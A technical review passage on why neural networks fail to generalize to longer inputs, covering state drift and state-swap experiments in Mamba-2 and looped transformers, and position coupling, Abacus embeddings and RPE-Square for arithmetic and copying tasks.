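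An experimenter could separate the two explanations by inserting a correct state at an untrained step and checking whether the next step is right. Suppose a network trained on up to 50 swaps fails on 80. The experimenter finds a 21-swap run that ends in the arrangement the network should have after swap 79, takes the final state from that run, and inserts it after swap 79 of the 80-swap run. If the network then gives the right arrangement after swap 80, it has a working update rule and the error was in its own state. If the answer is still wrong, a correct state isn't enough to fix the failure. Inserting a state for a different arrangement would show whether the network uses the inserted state or recomputes the answer from the text. If it uses the state, its answer should be the result of applying swap 80 to that different arrangement.

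The same insertion must first work at a trained length, for example between swaps 29 and 30. If it has no effect there, the network may have no running state to repair. The experimenter also has to choose the right layer, since the next position can't read a state that appears only in the last layer. For a network that combines segments in a tree, the corresponding test would replace the code for a whole segment and check whether the next level combines it correctly with its neighbour.

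Zhang and Li did a similar swap in recurrent networks that tracked even permutations of five objects. They took two runs and swapped the part of the state that encoded a class of arrangements, then gave both runs the same further inputs. The predicted classes followed from the inserted state, as expected if the network applies its update to whatever state it holds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* uses state swaps in looped transformers, where each pass through the layers can take the previous pass's state as input.

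## Recurrent and looped models whose state drifts

Recurrent models carry a running state from token to token, and looped transformers carry one from each pass through their layers to the next, whereas a fixed-depth transformer may have no running state to repair. In recurrent and looped models, researchers can record the state after every update, compare it with the states from training, and replace it with another.

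### States that did not occur in training

Recurrent language models such as Mamba-2 update their state by a rule of the form

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the input at position t, Aₜ controls how much of the old state survives, and Bₜ controls what the new input adds. The state starts at zero, and earlier tokens can affect the output only through it. Nothing in this design ties the models to the training lengths, yet their perplexity often rises on longer texts.

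Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, looked for the cause of length-generalization failure in the models' states. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters and a training context of 2,048 tokens, the state's standard deviation kept growing on longer texts, and at position 8,192 it was almost twice its value at position 2,048. A few heads caused this growth, while most stayed steady.

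A single-number state shows how heads can differ in this way. Suppose every token adds 1 and a fraction a of the old state survives each update. After t tokens, the state is (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a). With a = 0.99, it levels off near 100 within about 500 tokens, so training covers all its values. With a = 0.9999, it reaches 1,852 at position 2,048, the largest value in training, and 5,592 at position 8,192, about three times as large.

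Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that recurrent models fail on long texts because they overfit to the states seen in training, which are only some of the states that long texts produce. They call this the "unexplored states hypothesis". In support of overfitting, they found that models trained on longer contexts generalized better, that larger models needed longer contexts to generalize, and that extended training made generalization worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained with a context of 1,024 tokens handled longer texts at first, and failed only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

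They also compared the model's predictions with and without the beginning of a text. Removing the earliest tokens from an 8,192-token text considerably changed the prediction of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, although in ordinary prose a token thousands of places back should hardly affect the next word. The early tokens had left the model in a state that interfered with its use of the recent ones.

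### Starting from a later state

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on such states should help, even without longer texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by briefly training the published Mamba-2 models further from starting states other than zero. They chose the starting states in four ways:

- random noise
- noise with the mean and variance of the model's own final states, fitted separately for each head
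- the final state of an unrelated text, a method called state passing
- the final state of the preceding chunk of the same long text, known as truncated backpropagation through time.

The table shows the effect of 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
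| Fitted noise | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| State passing | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |
| Preceding chunk | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 tokens |

With 500 training steps, the range grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000. State passing did about as well as training on consecutive chunks, so the models didn't need to be trained on one continuous long text. The failure of noise in the largest model shows that a non-zero starting state was not enough, and that it had to resemble the states that long texts produce.

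After state passing, the 130-million-parameter model generalized even though its state norm was larger than the original's at almost every position and some heads had a larger spread, so the size of the state was not the problem. The state's distribution changed little after position 2,048, whereas the original's had kept shifting.

This is good evidence that the states matter, but the extra training also changed the weights that update and read out the state. A model could have learned to use unfamiliar states or to stop producing them, and the steadier distribution suggests at least some of the latter. It could also have lowered its perplexity by forgetting more, since very early tokens had less influence after the training. Results on other tasks suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on texts of about 2,000 tokens, the 780-million-parameter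 model could find a five-digit passkey anywhere in 256,000 tokens. Exact copying remained difficult. A small Mamba-2 trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly in strings of 300, and state passing raised this only to 47%.

### How two looped transformers follow a chain

State swaps avoid the problem of changed weights because the experimenter edits only the activations. *Beyond the Training Horizon* uses them in looped transformers that follow chains of relations between entities, as one might go from a person to her employer to the employer's home city. Each relation is a random rearrangement of the entities, so it never leads from two entities to the same next one. The input lists a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain.

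The looped block has three layers, and the models use no position encoding, so unfamiliar position IDs can't cause their failures. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens (a starting entity and up to 11 relations). The models learned only from final answers.

In one model, called the matched model here, the number of passes equals the input length, and every pass receives the original input again. The model keeps the current entity at a delimiter token after the last relation. On each pass, the delimiter attends to the next relation, and its state changes to represent the next entity. The logit lens recovered the correct entity from the delimiter at every step of 15-token inputs, but almost never from the relation tokens.

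The researchers then replaced the delimiter's state with the one from another chain at the same pass. If the model has a reusable update rule, it should apply the original chain's next relation to the inserted entity. It did so in 95.2% of cases at the 14th relation, three steps beyond training. By the insertion test proposed earlier for distinguishing a missing rule from a bad state, the matched model has the rule.

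The other, decoupled model trains with a random number of passes between 2 and 8, whatever the input length, and receives the input only once. It writes each new entity at the token of the relation that leads to it, so the computation advances along the input. In chains of 14 relations, inserting an entity from another chain at the fifth relation changed the final answer to the expected one in 73.4% of cases. Inserting one at the 12th relation produced the expected entity at the 13th in 56% of cases.

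### States that can be read but not used

In both models, the researchers found states whose content a readout could identify but which no longer worked in the next step.

A relation token in the matched model is "live" on the pass that uses it and "consumed" two passes later. The average difference between these states over relations 5 to 11 gives a live–consumed direction. On 20-token inputs, giving the 14th relation its consumed state just as the model was about to use it made the model skip to the 15th relation, and accuracy on the 14th step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the live–consumed direction to the consumed state restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The token named the same relation throughout, so the edit changed only whether the model treated that relation as still to be used.

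In the decoupled model, an entity's state is similarly called "fresh" when the logit lens can first read it and "aged" five passes later. The researchers copied the state of the second entity in a chain to the fifth relation's token, then measured whether the model applied the sixth relation to it. They report the probability that the logit lens gives to the expected entity, averaged over 64 chains and taken at the best pass, rather than an accuracy.

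The score was 0.650 with the fresh state and 0.038 with the aged state, although the logit lens still identified the entity in the aged state 96.9% of the time. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states (the fresh–aged direction) to the aged state raised the score to 0.698. Subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a readable state may not be usable. But it happened within the trained depth, so it does not by itself explain failure on longer chains. The researchers therefore also copied the same early entity to later positions, using the same direction each time.

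| Relation to apply | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh state | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.551 | 0.336 | 0.111 | 0.057 |
| Aged state | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Aged state plus direction | 0.698 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.555 | 0.217 | 0.115 |

The direction still helps beyond the 11 relations used in training, but even a fresh state becomes steadily less effective. Every column uses the same early entity state, so the decline must come from something else at the later positions. The cause may be the token that receives the entity. Resetting this token to its state before the first pass lowered the score for the sixth relation from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the token still clearly encoded the relation. At the 15th relation, with a different source entity, giving the token its own state from the pass in which the preceding entity emerged raised the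 score from 0.222 to 0.788. The entity and the relation can therefore both be intact while their states come from mismatched passes.

The same kind of result appeared in two more decoupled models and, for live and consumed states, in matched models trained on other tasks. Each model required a new estimate of the direction, and only one model was trained per configuration. Fresh and aged states also differ in size and in other ways, so the direction may combine several changes.

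### Replacing a state on a longer input

The matched model answered correctly on all 12-token inputs, 70.3% of 20-token inputs and 1.6% of 30-token inputs. To find where the longer runs went wrong, *Beyond the Training Horizon* compares pairs of inputs with 20 and 30 tokens. Both begin with the same entity and the same 19 relations, so the correct answers for the first 19 steps are the same. The longer input has ten more relations before the delimiter. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the shared relation tokens also have identical states in both runs. Only the delimiter can attend to the extra relations.

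At steps 12 to 19, the longer runs produced the right next entity 5.5% of the time. The researchers then took the delimiter's state from the shorter run, inserted it into the longer run at the start of the same pass, and let that pass finish. Accuracy rose to 83.6%, close to the shorter run's 84.0%. In one head, average attention to the required relation rose from 0.06 to 0.43, although they did not edit the attention directly.

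The swap locates the fault in the delimiter's state, since the update rule and relation tokens were good enough for nearly normal performance once that state was sound. However, the swap replaced the whole state, so it could have corrected which entity the state held as well as how the model encoded it. In a separate sample of 64 inputs of 30 tokens each, the first mistake came around the eighth step on average, so most of the longer runs had probably lost the right entity by step 12.

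Those first mistakes suggest that the encoding had degraded too. Under the logit lens, the most likely entity had an average probability of only about 0.035, so the state did not clearly represent any entity. If the state had clearly represented a wrong entity and the rule still worked, the model should have applied the next relation to that entity, but it did so in only 2 of the 64 runs.

The researchers compared the paired runs at the same pass, so the gap between their states must come from the ten additional tokens rather than from extra passes. Yet these tokens were also present during the pass after the swap, when the model performed almost normally. The extra tokens therefore seem to do little harm in a single late pass that starts from a sound state, and most of the damage must arise during earlier passes and persist in the state. This is an inference from the swap, and blocking the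 delimiter's attention to the extra relations on selected passes could test it.

The relation tokens deteriorate separately, as the number of steps grows. The distance between live and consumed states along the live–consumed direction stayed near 28 up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd. A classifier fitted on relations 5 to 11 distinguished live tokens from unread ones with about 99% accuracy at relations 13 to 18, but only 49.8%, no better than guessing, at relations 19 to 25. This looks like crowding, though a linear classifier could also fail because the states now differ in another direction.

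### How errors accumulate

A model that carries its state forward also carries its mistakes forward. Let hₖ be the probability that step k goes wrong when all the steps before it were right. The probability that K steps in a row are right is then

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

This holds even if the errors are not independent, because each hₖ is conditioned on the earlier steps. With a constant error rate of 0.01 per step, the probability that every step is correct is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 for 12 steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100. Final accuracy can therefore fall from 89% to 37% even though the state is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1, so a decline with length is not in itself evidence of drift.

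A constant error rate per step does not explain the matched model's results. Under the formula, its 70.3% accuracy on 19 relations corresponds to an error rate of about 1.8% per step, which would give accuracies of about 82% on 11 relations and 58% on 29. The measured accuracies are 100% and 1.6%, so errors must become more likely per step on longer inputs.

The calculation assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake. In the sample of 30-token inputs, 22 of the 64 runs gave the right entity at some step after their first mistake, but none stayed right through the remaining steps. Extra passes didn't repair the decoupled model either. On chains of 19 relations, its accuracy peaked at 40.6% after 15 passes and had dropped to 23.4% by 30 passes.

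In some tasks, a later step can make an earlier error irrelevant. Suppose each step multiplies the current number by an input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. If the input is 10, the starting numbers 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so confusing them doesn't affect later steps. With modulus 50, the matched model generalized to longer inputs, even though the logit lens recovered the early numbers poorly. With a prime modulus and non-zero inputs, the same input never takes two different numbers to the same result, and the matched model generalized for modulus 11 but not for 19 or 29. Success on long inputs therefore doesn't prove that a model preserved every state, especially when the task can be solved without some of that information.

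### Where looped models return to chance

Swaps test more strictly whether a model preserves its state, because the same sequence of swaps never turns two different arrangements into the same one. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary transformers on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps of five coloured balls. The looped models made one pass per swap and learned only from the final arrangement. In the comparison below, each swap is a single token and the models use no position encoding. An answer is correct only if all five balls are in the right places, so guessing among the 120 arrangements would succeed 0.8% of the time.

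| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one shared layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, four wider shared layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, seven layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, twelve wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The seven-layer model uses about as much computation in training as the looped model with one layer, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But the best looped model also failed on 40 to 80 swaps, where it was right 0.2% of the time and placed 22.0% of the individual balls correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

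As in the other rearrangement tasks, longer sequences don't require any new state values. A constant error rate per swap doesn't explain the results either. If the one-layer model's 90.6% accuracy applied at about 15 swaps, such a rate would still give about 82% at 30, far above the 4.6% on the longer sequences. The encoding of the state may have deteriorated, but Jung and colleagues report accuracies, not activations, so their experiment can't distinguish this from other effects of a longer input.

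Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the input. With standard sinusoidal position encoding, accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps dropped from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a short sentence instead of a token, the one-layer looped model needed position encoding to solve the training lengths, and it then got only 0.3% of the slightly longer sequences right. The loop repeats the same operation on each pass, but it also has to find the right swap in the input, and both changes make that search harder.

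In a model with two shared layers, running 25% more passes than swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but running three times as many passes as swaps gave only 24.4%. If each pass only moved the state further from the trained region, even the first extra passes should have lowered accuracy. They seem to have corrected or completed some of the computation before further passes reduced the gain.

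### Controlling what each pass does

Wang and colleagues handled much longer sequences by controlling the content and size of the state. They converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 24 layers, into a looped model that repeats the middle eight. Their method, Progress-Aligned Recurrence, trains pass k to produce the state after the first k moves. After each pass, it also rescales every token's vector to its size after the first pass, so the state can't grow or shrink as the loop continues.

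The table shows the results without one or both of these constraints. The models were trained on up to 16 rearrangements of five items and tested on 256. The question was about one item, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Where a cell has several figures, each comes from a separate training run.

| Training target | Size of the state | Accuracy at 256 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer after every pass | Fixed | 21%, 21% |
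| Final answer after the last pass | Free | 15% |
| Final answer after the last pass | Fixed | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after the same number of moves | Free | 20% |
| State after the same number of moves | Fixed | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Without rescaling, even the model trained with a target for every pass fell below 60% accuracy at about 29 moves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to drift, based on the loss of accuracy. Since they trained each version separately, the versions may also have learned different updates.

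This seems to conflict with state passing, where a larger state did no harm. Both results make sense if the size of a state matters less than whether the model saw similar states in training. State passing added the states of long texts to the training distribution, whereas rescaling only keeps the state's size within the range covered in training. Rescaling alone wasn't enough because a vector of normal size can still point in an unfamiliar direction or encode the wrong arrangement.

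In a stricter test with training on up to 32 moves, the full method correctly located all five items in 95.5% of 512-move sequences, averaged over six runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. By the formula above, that average requires an error rate of about 1 in 11,000 moves. Results were less reliable in the larger Qwen2.5 models mentioned earlier, where averages over three runs ranged from 58% to 81% at 256 moves in the easier test.

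The model lost even a correct final state if it kept running after the sequence ended. At 512 moves, accuracy fell to near zero within a few extra passes, so Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished. They also tried training it to hold the final answer during extra passes, but accuracy at 512 moves then fell below 1%. Apparently, the same layers could not easily learn both to update a state and to leave it unchanged.

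One version of Wang and colleagues' model, trained on final answers without labels for the intermediate states, failed for a different reason. It was still accurate on individual items at 256 moves but fell to chance at 512. Errors that build up gradually would not normally cause such an abrupt drop, and they suspected the position signal. They fine-tuned the model with position IDs multiplied by random factors of up to 8, which raised accuracy on complete arrangements at 512 moves to as much as 99.7%. A looped model can therefore learn a correct state update and still fail because it can't locate the next move.

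### Why ordinary transformers may fail differently

The swap between the 20-token and 30-token runs is the strongest causal evidence that a broken state can make a network fail beyond its training lengths. Replacing one token's state, without changing the weights, restored the next step at untrained depths. By comparison, Dong and colleagues' repair replaced a position signal, and most of Dai and Fan's edits to the count had little effect once the models had begun to fail.

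Looping makes this kind of failure more likely, however. A slight distortion in the state returns as input to the same layers on every pass, and longer problems usually require more passes. An ordinary 12-layer transformer makes 12 updates at each position whether the input has 20 tokens or 2,000. Its state may still become distorted, but a longer input doesn't add passes in which the distortion can grow.

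In the looped models, the faulty state is the one that the next step needs, as the state-swapping experiments confirm. But if an ordinary transformer recomputes the arrangement from all the swaps at every position, inserting a correct arrangement at one position may not help at the next. The looped models that researchers analysed in detail were also small, had no position encoding and learned artificial tasks from scratch, whereas a large pretrained model may combine several methods of tracking state.

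The harm done by extra tokens may carry over to ordinary transformers more readily than drift over many passes does. In those models too, the token that produces the answer attends to the whole input, so extra tokens can disturb the information it gathers. But the matched model performed a single step almost normally despite the ten extra relations, provided that it started from a sound state. A network with only a few layers may not repeat the disturbance enough times for it to cause a failure.

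## Position coupling

One of Wang and colleagues' looped models had learned a correct state update but failed on long inputs because it couldn't locate the next move. Position coupling helps a network find the right tokens by giving the same position ID to tokens that play matching roles, such as the tens digits of two numbers and of their sum. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers this way on additions of up to 30 digits. The networks then added 200-digit numbers almost perfectly.

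### Adding with shared position IDs

The method prepares each addition in four steps:

1. Pad the shorter number with zeros until both have the same length, and pad the sum to one digit more.
2. Reverse the sum, so that the network writes the units first. Carries move upwards from the units, so a network that started with the highest digit would have to work out all the carries in advance.
3. Give digits of equal place value the same ID, and neighbouring places consecutive IDs.
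4. In training, start the IDs at a random value for each example, below a fixed maximum. In testing, always start at the same value.

For example, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=2070. If the random start is 6, the IDs are:

| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

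The plus and equals signs get ID 9 because they stand next to digits with ID 8. The extra digit of the sum gets ID 5 because it follows a digit with ID 6.

To write the next digit, the network needs the two digits whose ID is one lower than the current token's, plus any carry. It can work out the carry from the three digits that share the current token's ID. If a and b are the digits being added at that place, s is the digit already written there, c is the incoming carry and c′ is the outgoing one, then

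a + b + c = s + 10c′, so a + b − s = 10c′ − c.

The difference a + b − s is therefore 9 or 10 if there is an outgoing carry, and 0 or −1 if there isn't.

| Current token | Digits to add | a + b − s | Carry | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (ID 9) | 3 + 9 = 12 | no digits yet | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (ID 8) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (ID 7) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 (ID 6) | none | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

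Each step uses at most five digits, however long the numbers are, and the network doesn't have to store a carry from one step to the next. Trained networks seem to work in much the same way. Cho and colleagues trained a network with one layer and two attention heads on numbers of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit additions. One head attended to the two digits to be added, and the other to the three that determine the carry.

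Ordinary numbering makes these digits much harder to find. When the network is about to write the k-th digit of the sum of two n-digit numbers, the two digits it must add are 2k − 1 and n + 2k tokens back. The largest distance is 3n, which is 90 tokens for 30-digit numbers and 600 for 200-digit ones. With coupling, the digits to add always have an ID one lower than the latest token's.

### How far coupled networks generalize

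Cho and colleagues counted a length as solved if the median network got more than 95% of the sums completely right. For one-layer networks with four heads, the results were:

| Longest numbers in training (digits) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest numbers solved (digits) | 70 | 135 | 200 | 200 |

The position IDs only covered additions of up to 200 digits, so the last two networks might have handled longer ones. With a larger range of IDs, training on up to 160 digits was enough for 500-digit additions, but training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not.

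Unfamiliar IDs can't explain why the first network stopped at 70 digits, because the random starts had exposed it to the whole range. Attention dilution may be the cause, since a 10-digit addition has about 35 tokens and a 70-digit one about 215, so attention to the right digits can be spread across many more tokens. Another possibility is that short examples train each ID's vector less often, since each example covers only a small part of the range.

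Networks trained with a random starting position ID but no coupling, so that every token had its own ID, didn't generalize well, and neither did networks with no position encoding. Index hints, an earlier remedy by Zhou and colleagues, put matching labels in the text itself, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2. In Cho and colleagues' tests, hints worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70. Hints also double the length of the text, and the network has to write the labels as well as the digits.

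Coupled position IDs can also be used with rotary encoding. A 12-layer network with ordinary rotary encoding failed as soon as the numbers exceeded 40 digits, the maximum in its training data, whereas one with coupled IDs generalized much better, up to 100 digits. During training, Cho and colleagues also multiplied the rotation angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5, so coupling may not account for all of the improvement.

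Accuracy also depended on number format and network depth. One-layer networks were nearly perfect when the numbers were padded and either the sum or all the numbers were reversed. Without any reversal, they made some errors even at trained lengths. Networks with one to five layers did about equally well, but six-layer networks did slightly worse. Padding and reversing the numbers slightly reduced the six-layer networks' accuracy. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at trained lengths. The best six-layer networks were still nearly perfect at 200 digits, so the architecture didn't prevent length generalization.

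They also proved that one layer with two heads can add any two numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the size of the network's vectors and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 37 dimensions, the limit is 1,022 digits, and with 57 it is more than a million. The limit grows this fast because k components with two possible values each can distinguish 2^k IDs. The proof leaves out normalization and gives suitable weights without showing that training would find them.

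A one-layer network without any position signal can't solve the task. It must give 653+049 and 356+049 the same first output digit, because the two inputs contain the same tokens. But the answers are written in reverse, so the first digits should be 2 and 5. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a network could get at most 6.2% of 3-digit additions right, and at most 0.13% of 5-digit ones.

### Other tasks

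Position coupling also works on several tasks besides adding two numbers. Networks trained to copy or reverse strings of up to 40 digits were almost perfect at 300 digits. Three-layer networks trained to add three numbers of up to 40 digits were reliable up to 90 digits. A one-layer network couldn't learn to multiply a long number by a two-digit one, even at the trained lengths, but deeper networks trained with long numbers of up to 40 digits generalized to 90.

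Cho and colleagues tested position coupling in two dimensions on boards from the game Minesweeper. The network is given the locations of the mines and must output, for every empty cell, how many of its eight neighbours contain mines. Each cell gets one ID for its row and another for its column. After training on boards with sides of 5 to 9 cells, the network was over 98% accurate on boards up to 12 by 12 and nearly 90% accurate on 14-by-14 boards. A network without position encoding failed even on the trained sizes. When rows and columns used separate tables of vectors instead of sharing one, the network generalized only to 10-by-10 boards, and Cho and colleagues have no explanation for this.

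The task is to count neighbours, but the counts never exceed 8, whatever the size of the board. A larger board requires the network to find more neighbours in more places without having to represent a larger count.

### Abacus embeddings

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently developed nearly the same method and called it Abacus embeddings. They write all numbers with the units digit first and add no padding, so a digit's ID is its place in its own number. The addition 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356+94=207, with the IDs 1, 2, 3 for the first number, 1, 2 for the second and 1, 2, 3 for the sum. Software can assign these IDs just by finding where each number begins. In training, the IDs start at a random value between 1 and 100.

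McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Accuracy on longer additions, up to 100 digits, was 92.9%, and it rose to 99.1% when they reused layers in a loop and fed the original input into every layer again. The networks could handle numbers of up to 120 digits. This limit is about the highest position ID covered in training, since a 20-digit number whose IDs start at 100 ends at 119. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't go beyond the trained IDs, although a larger range of random starts would extend the limit.

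Abacus embeddings combine well with rotary encoding and with FIRE, which adjusts attention scores by a learned function of distance. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among the remedies for weak arithmetic. They help less with multiplication. Looped networks trained with Abacus embeddings on numbers of up to 15 digits multiplied numbers of those lengths almost perfectly, but Cho and colleagues describe their generalization to longer numbers as poor.

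The sorting results show more precisely what the IDs contribute. McLeish and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then tested them on up to 30 numbers, up to 30 digits per number, or both.

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | 55.32% | 68.63% | 67.28% |
| Longer lists | 21.35% | 9.67% | 21.11% |
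| Longer numbers and lists | 3.73% | 2.65% | 4.48% |

Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but made longer lists harder. This makes sense because their IDs mark a digit's place within a number, but not which number in the list the digit belongs to.

### More numbers and larger carries

A follow-up study, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha et al., 2024), gave every token a second ID showing which number it belonged to. The networks were trained to add 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. Before giving the answer, they wrote out the running total after adding each number, and the second ID linked each number to its total. The best configuration, with two layers and two heads per layer, had a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest of these problems requires 1,023 correct tokens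 in a row, so 90% accuracy means about one error per 10,000 tokens.

Without the running totals, coupling by place value alone gave near-zero accuracy outside the trained range. Multiplication was even harder when both factors could have up to 10 digits. Without written intermediate results, the coupled network failed even on the trained sizes, apart from weak generalization when one factor was short. With written intermediate results and three position IDs per token, networks multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit ones with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

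The size of the carry may be part of the reason. When a network adds m numbers directly, the carry from one place to the next can reach m − 1. When it multiplies two numbers and the shorter one has m digits, the carry can reach 9m − 1. The table compares these limits with the results for coupling without written intermediate steps.

| Task | Largest carry in training | Largest carry in testing | Result beyond training |
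|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 1 | 1 | Works from 30 digits to 200 |
| Add three numbers | 2 | 2 | Works from 40 digits to 90 |
| Multiply by a two-digit number | 17 | 17 | Works from 40 digits to 90 |
| Add up to 10 numbers, then up to 30 | 9 | 29 | Near-zero accuracy |
| Multiply factors of up to 10 digits, then up to 30 | 89 | 269 | Fails even on trained sizes |

Position coupling alone works when the carry stays in a fixed range and fails when the carry grows. A rule for adding ten numbers might break at eleven. With up to ten numbers, the incoming carry is a single digit, so the network can compute it from the digits one place lower, much as it does for two numbers. With eleven, the incoming carry can be 0 or 10, and both leave the same digit in the sum, so the network has to use digits from even lower places.

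But larger carries can't be the whole explanation, because the near-zero accuracy apparently extended to sums of ten or fewer numbers with more digits, whose carries stay in the trained range. The number of digits that the network must combine at each step also grows in the last two rows. Cho and colleagues saw this in a six-layer network with FIRE that added eleven numbers without running totals and, at every step, spread its attention over the matching digits of all eleven.

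*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealized attention heads generalize to longer sequences if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. The proof also assumes a form of locality, which an idealized version of position coupling makes unnecessary. Adding two numbers meets the first condition because each step depends on five digits, but adding ever more numbers doesn't meet it.

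Parity doesn't meet the condition either, because its answer depends on every digit. In the follow-up study, networks that had to output the parity directly dropped to chance accuracy just past the trained lengths with each of three position encodings.

### New dimensions in the problem

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, explain the difficulty of longer problems without referring to the network's internal states. They describe the addition of two n-digit numbers as a hidden list of n pairs of digits:

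h = [(x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁)].

Each pair is one dimension of the problem. In training on 3-digit numbers, the fourth pair is always (0, 0), so the data can't show how it affects the sum. Text length doesn't reliably measure this difficulty, since "1+1234" is shorter than "123+123" but has four dimensions instead of three.

In a simpler example adapted from theirs, the correct rule is 4x₁ + 3x₂, but x₂ is 0 in all the training data. The rules 4x₁ and 4x₁ − 7x₂ fit the data equally well. If the network can only learn multiples of 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the data determine that the multiple is 5, which gives the correct rule. The restriction on the network supplies the information about x₂ that the data lack.

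Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. All solutions do equally well on problems with more dimensions when their performance is averaged over every function that agrees with the training data. Success on these problems therefore depends on assumptions built into the network or its training, and position encodings are one way to build them in.

One analysis used a simplified form of attention in which the scores depend only on position. When each position has its own vector and training starts from very small values, the scores for untrained positions stay practically at zero. A relative encoding uses the same value for a given distance at every position, so it can generalize if every distance the task needs occurs in training.

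Ordinary distances don't meet this condition even for copying a string. Suppose the input is a start token, n letters and an equals sign, and the network then writes the letters again. At each step, the next letter to copy is n tokens back. A network trained on strings of up to 5 letters has never had to copy from 8 tokens back, which an 8-letter string requires.

Chen and colleagues' encoding, RPE-Square, compares two distances instead. For the current token j and an earlier token i, it looks up a learned value for

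(j − l) − (i − k),

where l and k are the positions of two reference tokens. The encoding averages over all possible reference tokens, with attention weights that let the network learn which ones to use. In the copying task, l should be the equals sign and k the start token. After the network has copied three letters, the current token is 3 places after the equals sign, and the next letter to copy is 4 places after the start. The difference is 3 − 4 = −1, whether the string has 5 letters or 8. Position coupling creates the same kind of constant relation, but there the designer assigns the matching IDs by hand.

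The experiments support this reasoning over a small range. GPT-2 networks trained on strings of 1 to 5 letters copied strings of 6 to 10 letters almost perfectly with RPE-Square but hardly generalized with a standard relative encoding. On addition without padding, networks trained on numbers of up to 4 digits generalized to 5 digits with RPE-Square but not with the standard encoding. After ten times as much training, the RPE-Square network was nearly perfect.

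Chen and colleagues also compared six encodings on these two tasks and three others: parity with written steps, multiplication by one digit, and division by one digit. Only RPE-Square and Abacus embeddings generalized on all five, and RPE-Square did better overall. The design still depends on the task. For sums modulo 10, only the units digits matter, so Chen and colleagues built another encoding that directly represents the distance from a reference token.

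This account resembles the claim that training covers only part of the state space, but its dimensions are those of the problem, not of the network's activations. A 200-digit addition has 170 more digit pairs than the 30-digit additions used in training, yet the carry still has only two possible values. New dimensions therefore don't always require new states. They do when the state is a growing count, and the theorem's logic then applies to the state representation too.

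### Address and carried state

To add two numbers, a network must track where to find the next digits (the address) and the current carry (the state). With ordinary position numbering, the addresses grow with the length of the numbers, while the carry is always 0 or 1. Position coupling keeps the addresses within the range seen in training, so its success fits the idea that networks without it fail to find the right digits. That success is little evidence about whether a network's representation of an unbounded count would extend to counts larger than those seen in training.

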